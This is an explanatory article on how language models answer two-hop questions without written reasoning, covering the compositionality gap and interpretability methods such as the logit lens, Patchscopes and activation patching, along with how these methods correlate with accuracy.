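# Multi-hop accuracy and internal compositional representations in language models

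## Two-hop questions and the two things measured

A two-hop question needs two facts in sequence. For example, answering "When was the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* born?" takes the fact that John Boyne wrote the book and then the fact that he was born in 1971. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer such questions directly, replying "1971" without mentioning Boyne. The numbers the model computes before replying may still represent Boyne, and researchers have methods for looking for that representation.

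One can measure both how often the final answer is right and how clearly the fact in between shows up inside the model. The Boyne example comes from *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025), which measured both on 18 tasks. The two measures were only weakly correlated across tasks, less than one would expect.

Let x be the book, f the step from a book to its author, and g the step from a person to a birth year. Then f(x) is John Boyne and g(f(x)) is 1971. Here f(x) is called the intermediate answer; in many papers it is called the bridge entity. The same form covers different tasks. For example, f can map the landmark Taq-i Kisra to Iraq, and g can map Iraq to Baghdad. Or f can map the word "bogus" to its antonym "authentic", and g can map "authentic" to the Spanish "auténtico". For longer chains, *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes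 each relation as a function from one entity to the next, so a question with k hops starts at an entity e₀ and applies k functions to reach the answer eₖ. Questions with two or more hops are called multi-hop questions.

### What happens between question and answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. Each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. Within a layer, attention moves information from one position to another, and the feed-forward block, or MLP, processes each position separately. A position's residual stream is its vector as it passes through the stack, including everything the layers have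 added so far. After the last layer, an output layer turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks the next token from these scores.

A language model produces one token with each pass through its layers. It then appends that token to the text and uses the longer text as input for the next pass, which is why writing out steps helps so much. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, use the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" A model that first writes "John Lennon" has the name in its input from then on and can look up his spouse starting from the first layer. If the model has to answer "Yoko Ono" immediately, it must do both lookups before it begins its reply. Reasoning inside the model without writing out the intermediate step is called latent reasoning.

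Khandelwal and Pavlick prompt the model with ten solved examples, each just an input and an output (a book title, then a year), followed by a new title. They deliberately leave out any mention of authors, because a phrase like "the author of" might itself push the model towards the two-step route.

### The compositionality gap

A model can miss the question about Boyne because it has the wrong author or the wrong year. Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, proposed a measure that excludes those cases. They asked GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts, and also asked about each hop separately. The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong, out of those for which it answers both single-hop questions correctly.

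In a hypothetical set of 100 two-hop questions, a model answers both hops correctly for 80 and also answers the composed question correctly for 48 of those 80. It fails to compose the other 32, so the gap is 32/80, or 40%. This calculation excludes the 20 questions where the model missed at least one hop, regardless of how it answered the composed question.

Liu and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-hop questions. Among two-hop questions where the model got both hops right, it answered the full question correctly 609 times and incorrectly 420 times, a gap of 41%. Their counts give a gap of 59% for both three-hop and four-hop questions.

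*AgentCoMa* (2025) computes the gap differently, as the difference between two accuracies. Each problem in its benchmark combines a commonsense step with a mathematical one. It reports that models solved both steps in isolation 80% of the time and the combined problem 51% of the time, a gap of 29 points. In the invented example above, subtraction would give 32 points instead of 40%, if the model fails all the questions with a missing hop. Anyone comparing gaps from different papers needs to check how each was computed.

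Bigger models have smaller gaps, up to a point. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested a range of models on four representative tasks with 100 examples each. The gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% for the largest (405 billion), but it did not improve between the 70-billion model and the instruction-tuned 405-billion version. Models that write out their reasoning first had smaller gaps, with 31% for DeepSeek-R1 against 41% for DeepSeek-V3, and 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini against 49% for GPT-4o. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and o4-mini's smaller gap is hard to interpret because OpenAI does not publish how the model works and it can also use external tools.

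Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Composition Collapse* that one correct answer to a single-hop question does not show that the model knows the fact reliably. The model may fail on a paraphrase, so some apparent failures of composition may really be unreliable knowledge of the single facts. The researchers therefore included a question only if the model also answered every paraphrase of every single fact consistently. This stricter filter removed 15–44% of the cases that the usual one accepts, but the failure rate changed by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model. So the usual measure somewhat overstates the gap, but most of the gap remains.

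They also found that models that know the single facts about equally well can differ widely in how well they combine them. On questions that ask which of two events came first, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, all with 88–90% stable facts, failed 0%, 12% and 47% of the time. Each figure is based on 17 to 25 questions, so the exact values mean little, but so wide a spread is still hard to explain by missing facts.

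### How well recent models do without written steps

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published a test of latent reasoning in January 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released about two months earlier, correctly answered 60% of his two-hop questions and 34% of his three-hop questions without writing out any reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, answered 31% and 7% correctly.

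In a more recent study, *ImplicitHop* (October 2026), Detkov, Karish and colleagues built chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, the public database behind Wikipedia. They dropped any chain in which two non-neighbouring entities have a direct link, because a model could then skip a step. They switched off the models' written reasoning and scored each model only on chains whose facts it had all answered correctly when asked separately. Large open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families correctly answered 37–64% of the two-hop questions and at most 12% of those with four or more hops. Because of the filter, the compositionality gap is simply the share of questions answered wrongly, which is 36–63% at two hops. That is somewhat lower than the 39–72% that Khandelwal and Pavlick found for the Llama family, although the questions differ, so the comparison is loose. *ImplicitHop*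 tested only open models, so the January figures, now nine months old, are more relevant for closed ones.

An average also hides large differences between types of question. In an earlier test, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, found that the best models composed 80% of questions when the intermediate answer was a country and 5% when it was a year.

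Is it the chaining that is hard, or the recall? Detkov and colleagues repeated their test with the facts stated in the prompt, under invented names and among 16 decoy chains. All three models then got every two-hop question right, and at least 94% at three hops. That points to recall from memory. But the same paper contains a test that points the other way. Given a random network of 50 to 60 nodes as a list of connections, the models could name a neighbour of a node 99–100% of the time and a node exactly two steps away only 9–40% of the time, with all the information in front of them. (The task is harder than following a chain, since the model also has to rule out nodes that are only one step away.)

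Smaller models can fail at even simple chaining. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a prompt of seven short sentences: three give people's birth years, three say that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and the last asks when one of these other people was born. Guessing gives 33.3% accuracy. None of the models with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text reliably did better than guessing.

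### Why the intermediate answer should leave a trace

There is reason to expect a trace of the intermediate answer because each vector passes through the layers only once, from first to last. Balesni and colleagues argue that if a model stores the performer of "Imagine" around layer 20 and Lennon's spouse around layer 10, it identifies Lennon too late to look up his spouse. The two lookups work only in the right order, with the intermediate answer present in some vector after the first and before the second. If facts were stored at random depths, the order would be right about half the time, and more often if the model stores some facts in several places.

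Liu and colleagues call the general version the hop-aligned circuit hypothesis, and argue against it for longer chains. The hypothesis is that each hop has its own group of layers, which passes its result up to the next hop's group. If this is right, a researcher should find Boyne in the middle layers and 1971 in higher ones. When Boyne doesn't appear, or appears late, the model should tend to get the year wrong.

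Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) support this picture with an experiment on a small model in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on made-up facts and some of their two-hop combinations, then tested it on combinations it had not seen. By layer 5, they could read the intermediate answer from the model's vectors. They then replaced the vector for that answer with one for the same entity, taken from a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the final answer wrong. Later, the final answer stayed correct more and more often, and accuracy on the unseen combinations rose at the same time. The model had learned to represent an entity in much the same way wherever it occurred, which allowed it to combine facts in ways it had not seen.

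This result may not fully carry over to models trained on the web. Zhang and colleagues drew their facts at random, so x alone gave no clue to the final answer, and a model could get unseen combinations right only by composing. But a web page about a novel may give the author's birth year, and a model can learn to link the title directly to the year without going through the author. A model can also fail to compose facts that are stored in the correct order across its layers. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to store first-hop facts in lower layers and second-hop facts in higher ones, and it still could not compose the new facts without writing out the steps.

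### Behaviour and process

The question of whether compositional behaviour needs a compositional process long predates language models. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised it against the neural networks of their day in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observed that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". They called this property systematicity and argued that it arises because both thoughts are built from the same parts and the mind has operations that work on those parts. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, stress that this was a claim about representations, while most later tests of neural networks look only at behaviour.

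The other side starts from the observation that human reasoning often departs from logic. Khandelwal and Pavlick cite Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's work on judgements of probability as a source of the view that something other than rule-governed composition drives human reasoning. Researchers in this tradition model thought with heuristics, or with networks that represent each meaning across many units, without explicit symbols. For a long time, even they had to contend with the view that such networks merely match new inputs to learned templates. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, treat it as an open question whether networks need built-in symbolic machinery to compose or can learn to compose in training.

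Behaviour alone may not be enough to settle the matter. *From Frege to chatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) retells an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans. A toy language has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker knows the 20 words and a rule for joining them, while another has memorised all 100 sentences with their meanings. The two speakers are indistinguishable within the language. Evans proposed teaching both of them a new name in a single sentence, then testing whether they understand it with the other nine predicates. Only the speaker who knows the rule should be able to do this.

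Balesni and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. They trained models from 2024, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, then asked questions that required combining two facts. The models did no better than chance when both facts were invented, but often succeeded when one was real. For example, after training on the statement that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language. The model could not have memorised the answer to that question, so some latent composition does take place. This does not show that the model also composes when the question is about a famous book.

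A correct answer to a compositional task doesn't show how the model computed it. One of Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks is to add 10 to a number and double the result, which takes 699 to 709 and then to 1,418. A model could also double 699 first to get 1,398, then add 20 to get 1,418. Or it might get from 699 to 1,418 more directly. All of these methods give the same accuracy, so only examining the model's internals could distinguish them.

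To compare what they find inside the model with its accuracy, researchers mostly use r², the squared correlation. This is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation with another accounts for. It runs from 0, where a straight line doesn't help predict one from the other, to 1, where all the points lie exactly on a line. Khandelwal and Pavlick also applied it to behaviour alone. For a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, they compared, task by task, the share of examples where the model got every hop right with the share where it also got the composition right, and r² was 0.00.

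## How intermediate answers are read out of a model

To correlate accuracy with the trace of an intermediate answer, such as "John Boyne", researchers first have to quantify the trace. They start from the residual stream, which has one vector for each token position and layer. These vectors are not labelled with words, so researchers use a readout, a procedure that takes a vector and returns either a ranking of the vocabulary or a piece of text. An intermediate answer is decodable if a readout recovers it, so whether Boyne is decodable depends on the readout as well as on the model.

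### The logit lens

The simplest readout uses a part that every language model already has. The output layer normally processes only the vector from the last layer, but it can take a vector from any layer, since they all have the same length. The blogger nostalgebraist tried this on OpenAI's GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and called the method the logit lens, after the "logits", the scores that the output layer gives to tokens. In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the input is a vector of 1,600 numbers and the output is a score for each of 50,257 tokens. The operation in between is a single multiplication:

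scores = W · norm(h)

Here h is the internal vector, norm is the rescaling the model applies just before its output layer, and W is the output layer's matrix, with one row per token. A token scores high when the vector points strongly in the direction of that token's row.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the output layer normally receives the hidden state h at a given layer plus the updates from all the remaining layers. The logit lens sets those updates to zero, so its result is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. For example, when GPT-2 processed a sentence about a "model with 175", its top prediction was "million" partway through the layers but a comma by the last layer. An intermediate answer may rank only third or tenth, so researchers looking for one usually record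 its rank.

The logit lens assumes that the information lies in directions that the output layer reads. nostalgebraist imagines a model that breaks this assumption, in which each layer rotates the vector before doing anything else and the next layer accounts for the rotation. The model would lose no information and give the same answers, but the lens would return nonsense. He suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't work this way. Each layer only adds an update to the existing vector, so a direction tends to keep its meaning from layer to layer. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

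The assumption holds better in some models than in others. Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions in GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, all from 2022 or earlier. For BLOOM and OPT, the top-ranked token in more than half the layers was often the input token at that position. To address this, they proposed the tuned lens, which fits a linear map and an offset for each layer to convert its vectors to the last layer's format before applying the output layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes the tuned lens's readings as more faithful, especially in early layers.

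However, the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, which is a drawback for two-hop questions. For the question about *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, the final prediction is 1971, so a lens that matches it more closely isn't necessarily better at finding the intermediate answer, Boyne.

Another option is to train a separate classifier, called a probe, to recognise the intermediate answer in the vectors. A probe can find information in directions that the output layer doesn't read, but it needs labelled examples and may learn to use patterns that play no part in the model's own processing. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) notes that the logit lens avoids the latter problem because it involves no training, but that it measures alignment with only one projection and can miss much information that a different linear readout would find.

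### The internal entity recall score

Suppose a prompt reads "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The singer is Stevie Wonder, and the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" describes him without naming him. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, took the vector at the last token of that phrase, where a model that has worked out the singer should represent him. They applied the logit lens and converted the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The internal entity recall score is the logarithm of the probability of the first token of the name:

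recall score at layer ℓ = log P("Stevie"), with P computed from the vector at layer ℓ

For example, if the lens gives "Stevie" a probability of 1 in 1,000, the score is −6.9. If the probability is 1 in 100, the score is −4.6.

A single score means little because some names are likely in almost any sentence about music. Yang and colleagues therefore compared each prompt with an altered one. They replaced either the song, giving "the singer of 'Thriller'", or the relation, giving "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". Neither phrase refers to Stevie Wonder, so his score should be higher for the original prompt. If the model did not perform the first hop, his score would be higher for the original about half the time. Across 45,595 prompts, at the layer with the clearest effect, his score was higher for the original than for the prompt with a different song in 71% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter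 version of Llama 2 and 78% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

For the smaller model, the 71% came from the last layer. A vector there goes straight to the output layer, so no other position can use it. The lens there gives the model's prediction of the next word, and a writer might well follow "the singer of 'Superstition'" with the singer's name. So a high score at the last layer isn't evidence that the model identified the singer early enough to use that in finding his mother. The comparison with the replaced relation doesn't have this problem, since its peak for the same model came at layer 20, but the figure there was only 63%.

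### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, use the model itself to put a vector into words. They run the model on the original question and save the vector from one position and layer. Then they run it on a second prompt, the target prompt, which contains a placeholder. At a chosen layer of this run, they replace the placeholder's vector with the saved one. The remaining layers process the saved vector, and the researchers read the output. The saved vector is the only information from the original question that the second run receives.

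The logit lens is the special case in which the saved vector goes straight into the last layer, so no processing is left and the wording of the target prompt makes no difference.

One kind of target prompt, the token-identity prompt, consists of random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, such as "cat → cat; 12 → 12; blue → blue; ?". The saved vector replaces the one for the question mark, and the model, continuing the pattern, should output the token that the vector represents. The model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, so we can find the rank of an intermediate answer as with the logit lens. Unlike the logit lens, this method doesn't require the vector to be in the output layer's format already, because the remaining layers convert it.

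Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested how well this readout predicts a model's final output from its intermediate vectors. In four models of 6 to 13 billion parameters, it did better than both the logit lens and the tuned lens from layer 10 upwards, by up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. In the first ten layers, it did no better than the logit lens. Khandelwal and Pavlick, who used this readout to check their own results, point out that finding an intermediate answer is a somewhat different task from predicting the final output. They found broadly similar patterns with both readouts.

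The entity-description prompt produces text instead of a ranking. Liu and colleagues' prompt gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by a placeholder x. They replace x with the saved vector, and the model writes a name and a description. They count the intermediate answer as decoded if its name appears in the text.

Having a model describe a vector in words can show how it builds up its representation of an entity in the early layers, where the logit lens works badly. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took vectors from the end of the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". The model described those from the first layers as a country in the United Kingdom, the one from layer 4 as a title held by queens and female sovereigns, and the one from layer 6 as Diana herself, with her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles. A description can also contain a full name, whereas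 the logit lens ranks only single tokens.

But the text may also contain information that was not in the vector. Liu and colleagues note that vectors from shallow layers can produce more or less random descriptions, which often mention common entities such as countries and cities. When the intermediate answer is a country, some matches will be coincidences. Liu and colleagues filtered out descriptions that had little to do with the question, and the overall distribution of results changed noticeably only when they removed 90% of the descriptions.

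A more basic problem for two-hop questions is that a Patchscope can carry out a hop of its own. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the layers after the patch can add information. In one experiment, they took the vector for a company's name from an ordinary sentence and put it into a prompt that asked for the company's CEO. The output contained the right name 48% of the time, although the original sentence had not asked about a CEO. The output doesn't show whether the vector already held that fact or the model retrieved it after the patch. Similarly, a vector that represents only the title *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* might produce the description "a novel by John Boyne", even if the model never represented Boyne when it answered the question about the year.

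### The maximum reciprocal rank score

Khandelwal and Pavlick's prompts contain no phrase like "the author of", so there is no obvious position to check for the intermediate answer. The researchers therefore check every position in the query. For the song "Heartbreak Hotel", where the model should answer with Elvis Presley's birth year, these positions are the three tokens of the title and the few tokens after it, up to where the answer begins.

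An observation about GPT-2 shows why it helps to look beyond the final position. nostalgebraist gave the model a text in which the next word should be a repeat of "plasma". At the position just before the repetition, "plasma" ranked low until the very last layers, although the model then predicted it correctly. At the position of the first "plasma", the word remained unusually visible through the layers.

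To compute the score, Khandelwal and Pavlick apply the logit lens at each position and layer and find the rank of the first token of f(x), here "Elvis". They take the reciprocal of the rank, so first place gives 1 and tenth place gives 0.1. For each layer, they keep the highest value across positions. They plot these values against depth to show where in the model the intermediate answer is most visible, and call the curve a processing signature. They use the highest value across layers as the question's score and average these scores over all the questions in a task.

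Here is an invented example with two positions and four layers:

| Layer | Rank of "Elvis" at "Hotel" | Rank at the last position | Better rank | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40th | 2,500th | 40th | 0.025 |
| 14 | 4th | 310th | 4th | 0.25 |
| 18 | 7th | 2nd | 2nd | 0.5 |
| 24 | 60th | 9th | 9th | 0.11 |

The score for this question is 0.5, from the second place at layer 18. The other seven ranks have no effect on it.

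In half of the 18 tasks, there is another valid way to reach the answer. In the task of adding 10 and doubling, for example, a model can start with g(x), the doubled number, and in the task of finding a word's antonym in Spanish, it can translate the word first. For these tasks, either f(x) or g(x) counts as an intermediate answer, and the score uses whichever ranks higher. The factual tasks have no valid g(x), since a song, for example, has no year of birth.

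Khandelwal and Pavlick treat a score below 0.1 as very low, meaning that the intermediate answer never ranked in the top ten at any position or layer, and a score of at least 0.5 as high, meaning that it ranked first or second at least once. They found that 82% of the questions fell into one of these two groups for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3. They describe the distribution as having two peaks, which fits the idea that the model uses either a compositional or a direct route. However, the scale itself contributes to the two peaks, because only eight ranks, from third to tenth, lie between the cut-offs, while every rank from eleventh to the bottom of the vocabulary scores below 0.1. A move from second place to first adds 0.5 to the score, while a move from 10,000th to 11th adds only 0.09.

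### Where the score can go wrong

Because the logit lens ranks single tokens, the score uses only the first token of a name. For John Boyne that may be just "John", which is also the first name of John Steinbeck and John Grisham. A high rank might mean that the model represents Boyne specifically, or only that it represents some author with a common English first name. "United" could also stand for either the United States or the United Kingdom. The score can also miss Boyne when the logit lens gives a high rank to "Boyne" but not to "John".

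Because Khandelwal and Pavlick look at first tokens, they also have to drop some questions. If a model has to find the antonym "modern" and translate it into Spanish as "moderno", both words can begin with the same token, so a high rank for that token could reflect either word. They leave out all such cases, including any where the question shares a first token with the intermediate answer, such as "Toyota Alphard" and "Toyota". This makes the remaining scores easier to interpret, but the average for a translation task leaves out many words that look alike in the two languages.

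A token's rank also depends on how highly the lens scores other tokens. Suppose a vector clearly represents Elvis Presley, but the lens puts "Presley" and a lower-case "elvis" ahead of the token that counts. The score drops from 1 to 0.33, although the vector represents the singer just as clearly. The lens can also favour some tokens regardless of the question, which raises the rank of names that start with them. Belrose and colleagues compared the average probability the lens gave each token in GPT-Neo with the average in the model's final output, and found large differences in most layers.

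Taking the maximum over layers and tokens pushes scores up. A model with 28 layers and a query of seven tokens gives 196 places to check. If an irrelevant name had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the top two at each place, and the places were independent, it would do so at least once for 18% of the questions. With 14 tokens the figure would be 32%, so longer titles would tend to score higher by chance alone. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors, so the actual inflation is smaller, but it's hard to know by how much. Tasks with two valid intermediate answers also get an extra chance to score. A comparison with altered prompts, like the one Yang and colleagues made, would show how high the score goes when the name is unrelated to the question.

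Other problems push the score down. The logit lens can miss information that a vector holds. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) tested it on models that process sound and video as well as text, and in three of them the lens showed almost no trace of the correct answer at any layer. Probes trained on the same models' vectors still detected a signal about misleading inputs with 83–99% accuracy. The probes had the benefit of training and detected something slightly different, but the result makes it risky to treat a blank reading as proof that a vector holds no relevant information. Information can also be spread over several positions or layers, with too little in any one vector to give a high rank. Searching more places doesn't help, because the score is computed from each vector separately.

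The logit lens is least reliable in the early layers, where a model that composes has to find the first fact. A model might identify Elvis in layer 5 in a form the lens can't decode, and already have the year by the layer where the lens becomes useful. The ranking would then look the same as if the model had gone directly from the song to the year.

Even an intermediate answer that ranks first may not have been a step toward the final answer. A model about to output "auténtico" may bring up the English word "authentic" because the two mean the same, and "Iraq" may appear alongside "Baghdad" because texts often mention them together. In both cases the word could be a by-product of finding the final answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick acknowledge that some of the signals they decode may have no causal role. Conversely, *PatchLens* (2026) points out that information the model relies on later may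 never become a top-ranked token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internals, calls the logit lens correlational because it translates a vector into tokens without testing what those tokens do in the computation.

### Activation patching

Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal representation by changing it and seeing what happens to the answer. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, copy an internal vector from one run into the same place in the other, and let the remaining layers run. For example, one prompt might ask for the mother of the singer of "Superstition" and the other for the mother of the singer of "Thriller". A researcher copies the vector at the end of "the singer of 'Thriller'" over the corresponding vector in the "Superstition" run. If the model then names Michael Jackson's mother instead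 of Stevie Wonder's, the answer depended on something in that vector.

Usually the change is smaller, and researchers measure how much the probability of an answer rises or falls. Liu and colleagues, for instance, create a damaged run by adding random noise to the vector for the question's subject, then copy one vector at a time from that run into a normal one. If this lowers the probability of the right answer from, say, 0.60 to 0.45, that vector's effect is 0.15. Earlier studies often did the reverse, copying one normal vector into a damaged run. Liu and colleagues prefer their version because noise at the start can make the model process the question in an entirely different way, which makes it hard to tell what a later vector contributes under normal conditions.

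Patchscopes and activation patching both move a vector from one run to another. A Patchscope puts the vector into a prompt designed to bring out its content, to test what a model can extract from it. Activation patching puts it into another run of the task, to test whether the answer depends on it. The two methods can disagree. If "Elvis" ranks first in a vector that no later layer uses, replacing the vector won't change the year. Patching can also change the answer where no readout finds anything, because it copies every number in the vector.

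For the same reason, a successful patch doesn't show which part of the vector changed the answer. The vector at the end of "the singer of 'Thriller'" may represent Michael Jackson, but it may also carry the title of the song. If the model has learned a direct link from the song to the singer's mother, the title alone could change the answer. An unsuccessful patch doesn't prove that the information was irrelevant either, because the model may hold a second copy at another position and use that instead.

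## How strongly the internal measures correlate with accuracy

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured accuracy and the trace of the intermediate answer on 18 tasks. Nine are chains of facts, such as film to director to birth year, product to company to chief executive, or person to university to founder. In three, the model gives a word's antonym in Spanish, German or French. Four are arithmetic: adding 10 and doubling, adding 100 and doubling, doubling the remainder after division by 20, and doubling a number written out in words. In another, the model removes a word's last letter and spells the rest backwards, so "responsible" becomes "lbisnopser". In the last, it shifts a colour's hue by 120 degrees and names the new colour.

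Each task has between 743 and 4,996 questions, based on facts from Wikidata and the film database IMDb. The researchers kept well-known subjects with only one possible intermediate answer, such as books with a single author. They also left out landmarks and parks in their country's capital, because a model could otherwise get the capital right just by naming the city where the landmark or park is.

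The ten solved examples in each prompt never share an input, an intermediate answer or a final answer with the question. If the question is about *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, the examples won't include another book by Boyne or one by someone else born in 1971. The prompt doesn't say to find the author and then the author's birth year, so the model has to infer the task from the examples. A list of book titles and years might suggest years of publication, and a model that infers the wrong task will fail even if it can recall both facts and combine them. The researchers also tested prompts with instructions, but the correlations come from the prompts without them.

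The model always outputs its top-ranked token, and the answer counts only if it matches the expected one exactly. This is stricter for tasks with several reasonable answers than for tasks with only one, such as sums. For example, "bogus" has several reasonable antonyms, but a model that answers "genuino" (genuine) instead of "auténtico" gets no credit. Some of the differences in accuracy between tasks therefore come from the scoring.

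### The gap across tasks and models

For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, the compositionality gap ranges from 20% on the easiest task to 100% on the hardest, where the model failed every composition whose individual steps it answered correctly.

To compare more models, Khandelwal and Pavlick used four of the tasks: Spanish antonyms, adding 100 and doubling, the capital of a park's country, and the birth year of a book's author. The figures reported earlier for Llama 3, GPT-4o and o4-mini come from these four tasks. In OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, the gap fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion. In both Llama 3 and OLMo 2, each increase in size narrowed the gap less than the one before.

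With 100 questions per task, each of these figures is based on at most 400 questions, and on fewer when the model doesn't know all the steps. If 200 remain, the margin of error is about plus or minus 7 percentage points. The drops within each family and the difference between GPT-4o and o4-mini are much larger than that, but the 10-point gap between the largest Llama 3 (39%) and the largest OLMo 2 (49%) may be due to chance.

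A newer test suggests that small models still have a large gap, although easier questions shrink it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 handwritten two-hop chains, with questions that stated both relations. Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B knew all the individual facts but answered only 12 and 11 of the 20 composed questions, gaps of 40% and 45%. These gaps are well below the 72% for the smallest Llama 3, but the subjects are very famous and some questions are easy to answer without following the chain. For example, Khandelwal and Pavlick would have excluded the chain from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris because the tower is in Paris. The models typically failed by stopping after the first hop, such as answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

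### Five correlations

Khandelwal and Pavlick correlated accuracy with the strength of the trace in five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They did not do this for the largest Llama 3 models, GPT-4o or o4-mini, so the correlations below may not hold for models of that size.

| Model | r² | Size of r | Reduction in typical prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.22 | 0.47 | 12% |
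| Llama 3 3B Instruct | 0.14 | 0.37 | 7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.08 | 0.28 | 4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.37 | 7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.45 | 0.67 | 26% |

The r² values are from the paper, and the other two columns are calculated from them. The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, and its size is the square root of r². The last column, 1 − √(1 − r²), may be easier to interpret, because it is the fraction by which knowing the strength of the trace reduces the typical error in predicting accuracy. Suppose that guessing a model's average accuracy for every task is typically off by 20 percentage points. Predicting accuracy from the strength of the trace on each task, using the best-fitting straight line, reduces that error to 17.7 points for Llama 3 3B and 14.8 points for OLMo 2 13B, but hardly changes it for Llama 3 8B.

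Khandelwal and Pavlick report these correlations only as r², which shows the strength of a relation but not its direction, because squaring removes the sign. An r² of 0.22 could mean that tasks with a clearer trace of the intermediate answer had either higher or lower accuracy.

For Llama 3 3B, the trace may still be a better guide to accuracy than the model's knowledge of the single facts. The trace had an r² of 0.22 with accuracy, while the share of questions for which the model knew every step had an r² of 0.00 with the share it also composed correctly. The two values are not strictly comparable, because the first covers fewer tasks than the second's 18. The trace leaves 78% of the variation unexplained, but that is a poor reason to dismiss it when the more obvious explanation accounts for almost none.

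OLMo 2 13B is the exception, with an r of 0.67. Khandelwal and Pavlick call this correlation weak too, but it would count as fairly strong in most fields. Among the Llama models, r² is lower for the 8-billion-parameter model than for either of the 3-billion ones, so they don't support the idea that larger models depend more on the intermediate answer, even though OLMo 2 13B is the largest of the five models. With only five models, it's hard to tell whether OLMo 2 13B works differently or its result is partly luck.

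### What each point stands for

In each correlation, every data point is one task, such as the antonym task in Spanish or the task of finding a film director's birth year. The researchers calculated a task's internal measure and its accuracy from different sets of questions.

The first is accuracy, which appears to be the share of all the task's questions that the model gets right, whether or not it knows the single facts. The second is the average of the internal score from the previous section, which is the best reciprocal rank the intermediate answer reaches at any layer and position. This average includes only questions where the model got every hop and the composition right.

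Access to the facts can greatly affect accuracy even when the question stays the same. Detkov and colleagues found that models correctly answered 2–6% of six-hop questions from memory, 4–29% when the prompt gave the facts under invented names, and 36–71% when it gave them under their real names, which let the models also draw on memory. Accuracy on multi-hop questions therefore depends on more than whether the model takes a compositional route.

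The restriction to right answers in the second number has a larger effect. It means that a task's score doesn't show whether the intermediate answer was also visible when the model failed. Two tasks can then have the same accuracy and the same average score even though the trace matters in one and not in the other. Here is an invented example, in which every question scores either 1 (a clear trace) or 0 (none):

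| | Questions with a trace | Right | Questions without a trace | Right | Accuracy | Average score of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task P | 300 | 180 (60%) | 300 | 90 (30%) | 45% | 0.67 |
| Task Q | 400 | 180 (45%) | 200 | 90 (45%) | 45% | 0.67 |

In task P, the model is twice as likely to be right when a trace of the intermediate answer is present, while in task Q the trace makes no difference. Both tasks would appear at the same point on the graph, because the average score combines how often the trace is present with how often the model is right when it is. The correlation between the graph's two measures therefore can't show whether a clearer trace makes a right answer more likely within a task.

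Khandelwal and Pavlick take the weak correlation to suggest that models can use both routes effectively. The many right answers with no trace of an intermediate answer are good evidence that the model doesn't need a *decodable* one to be right. But "effectively" also implies something about how often each route succeeds, and measuring that would require counting the failures on each.

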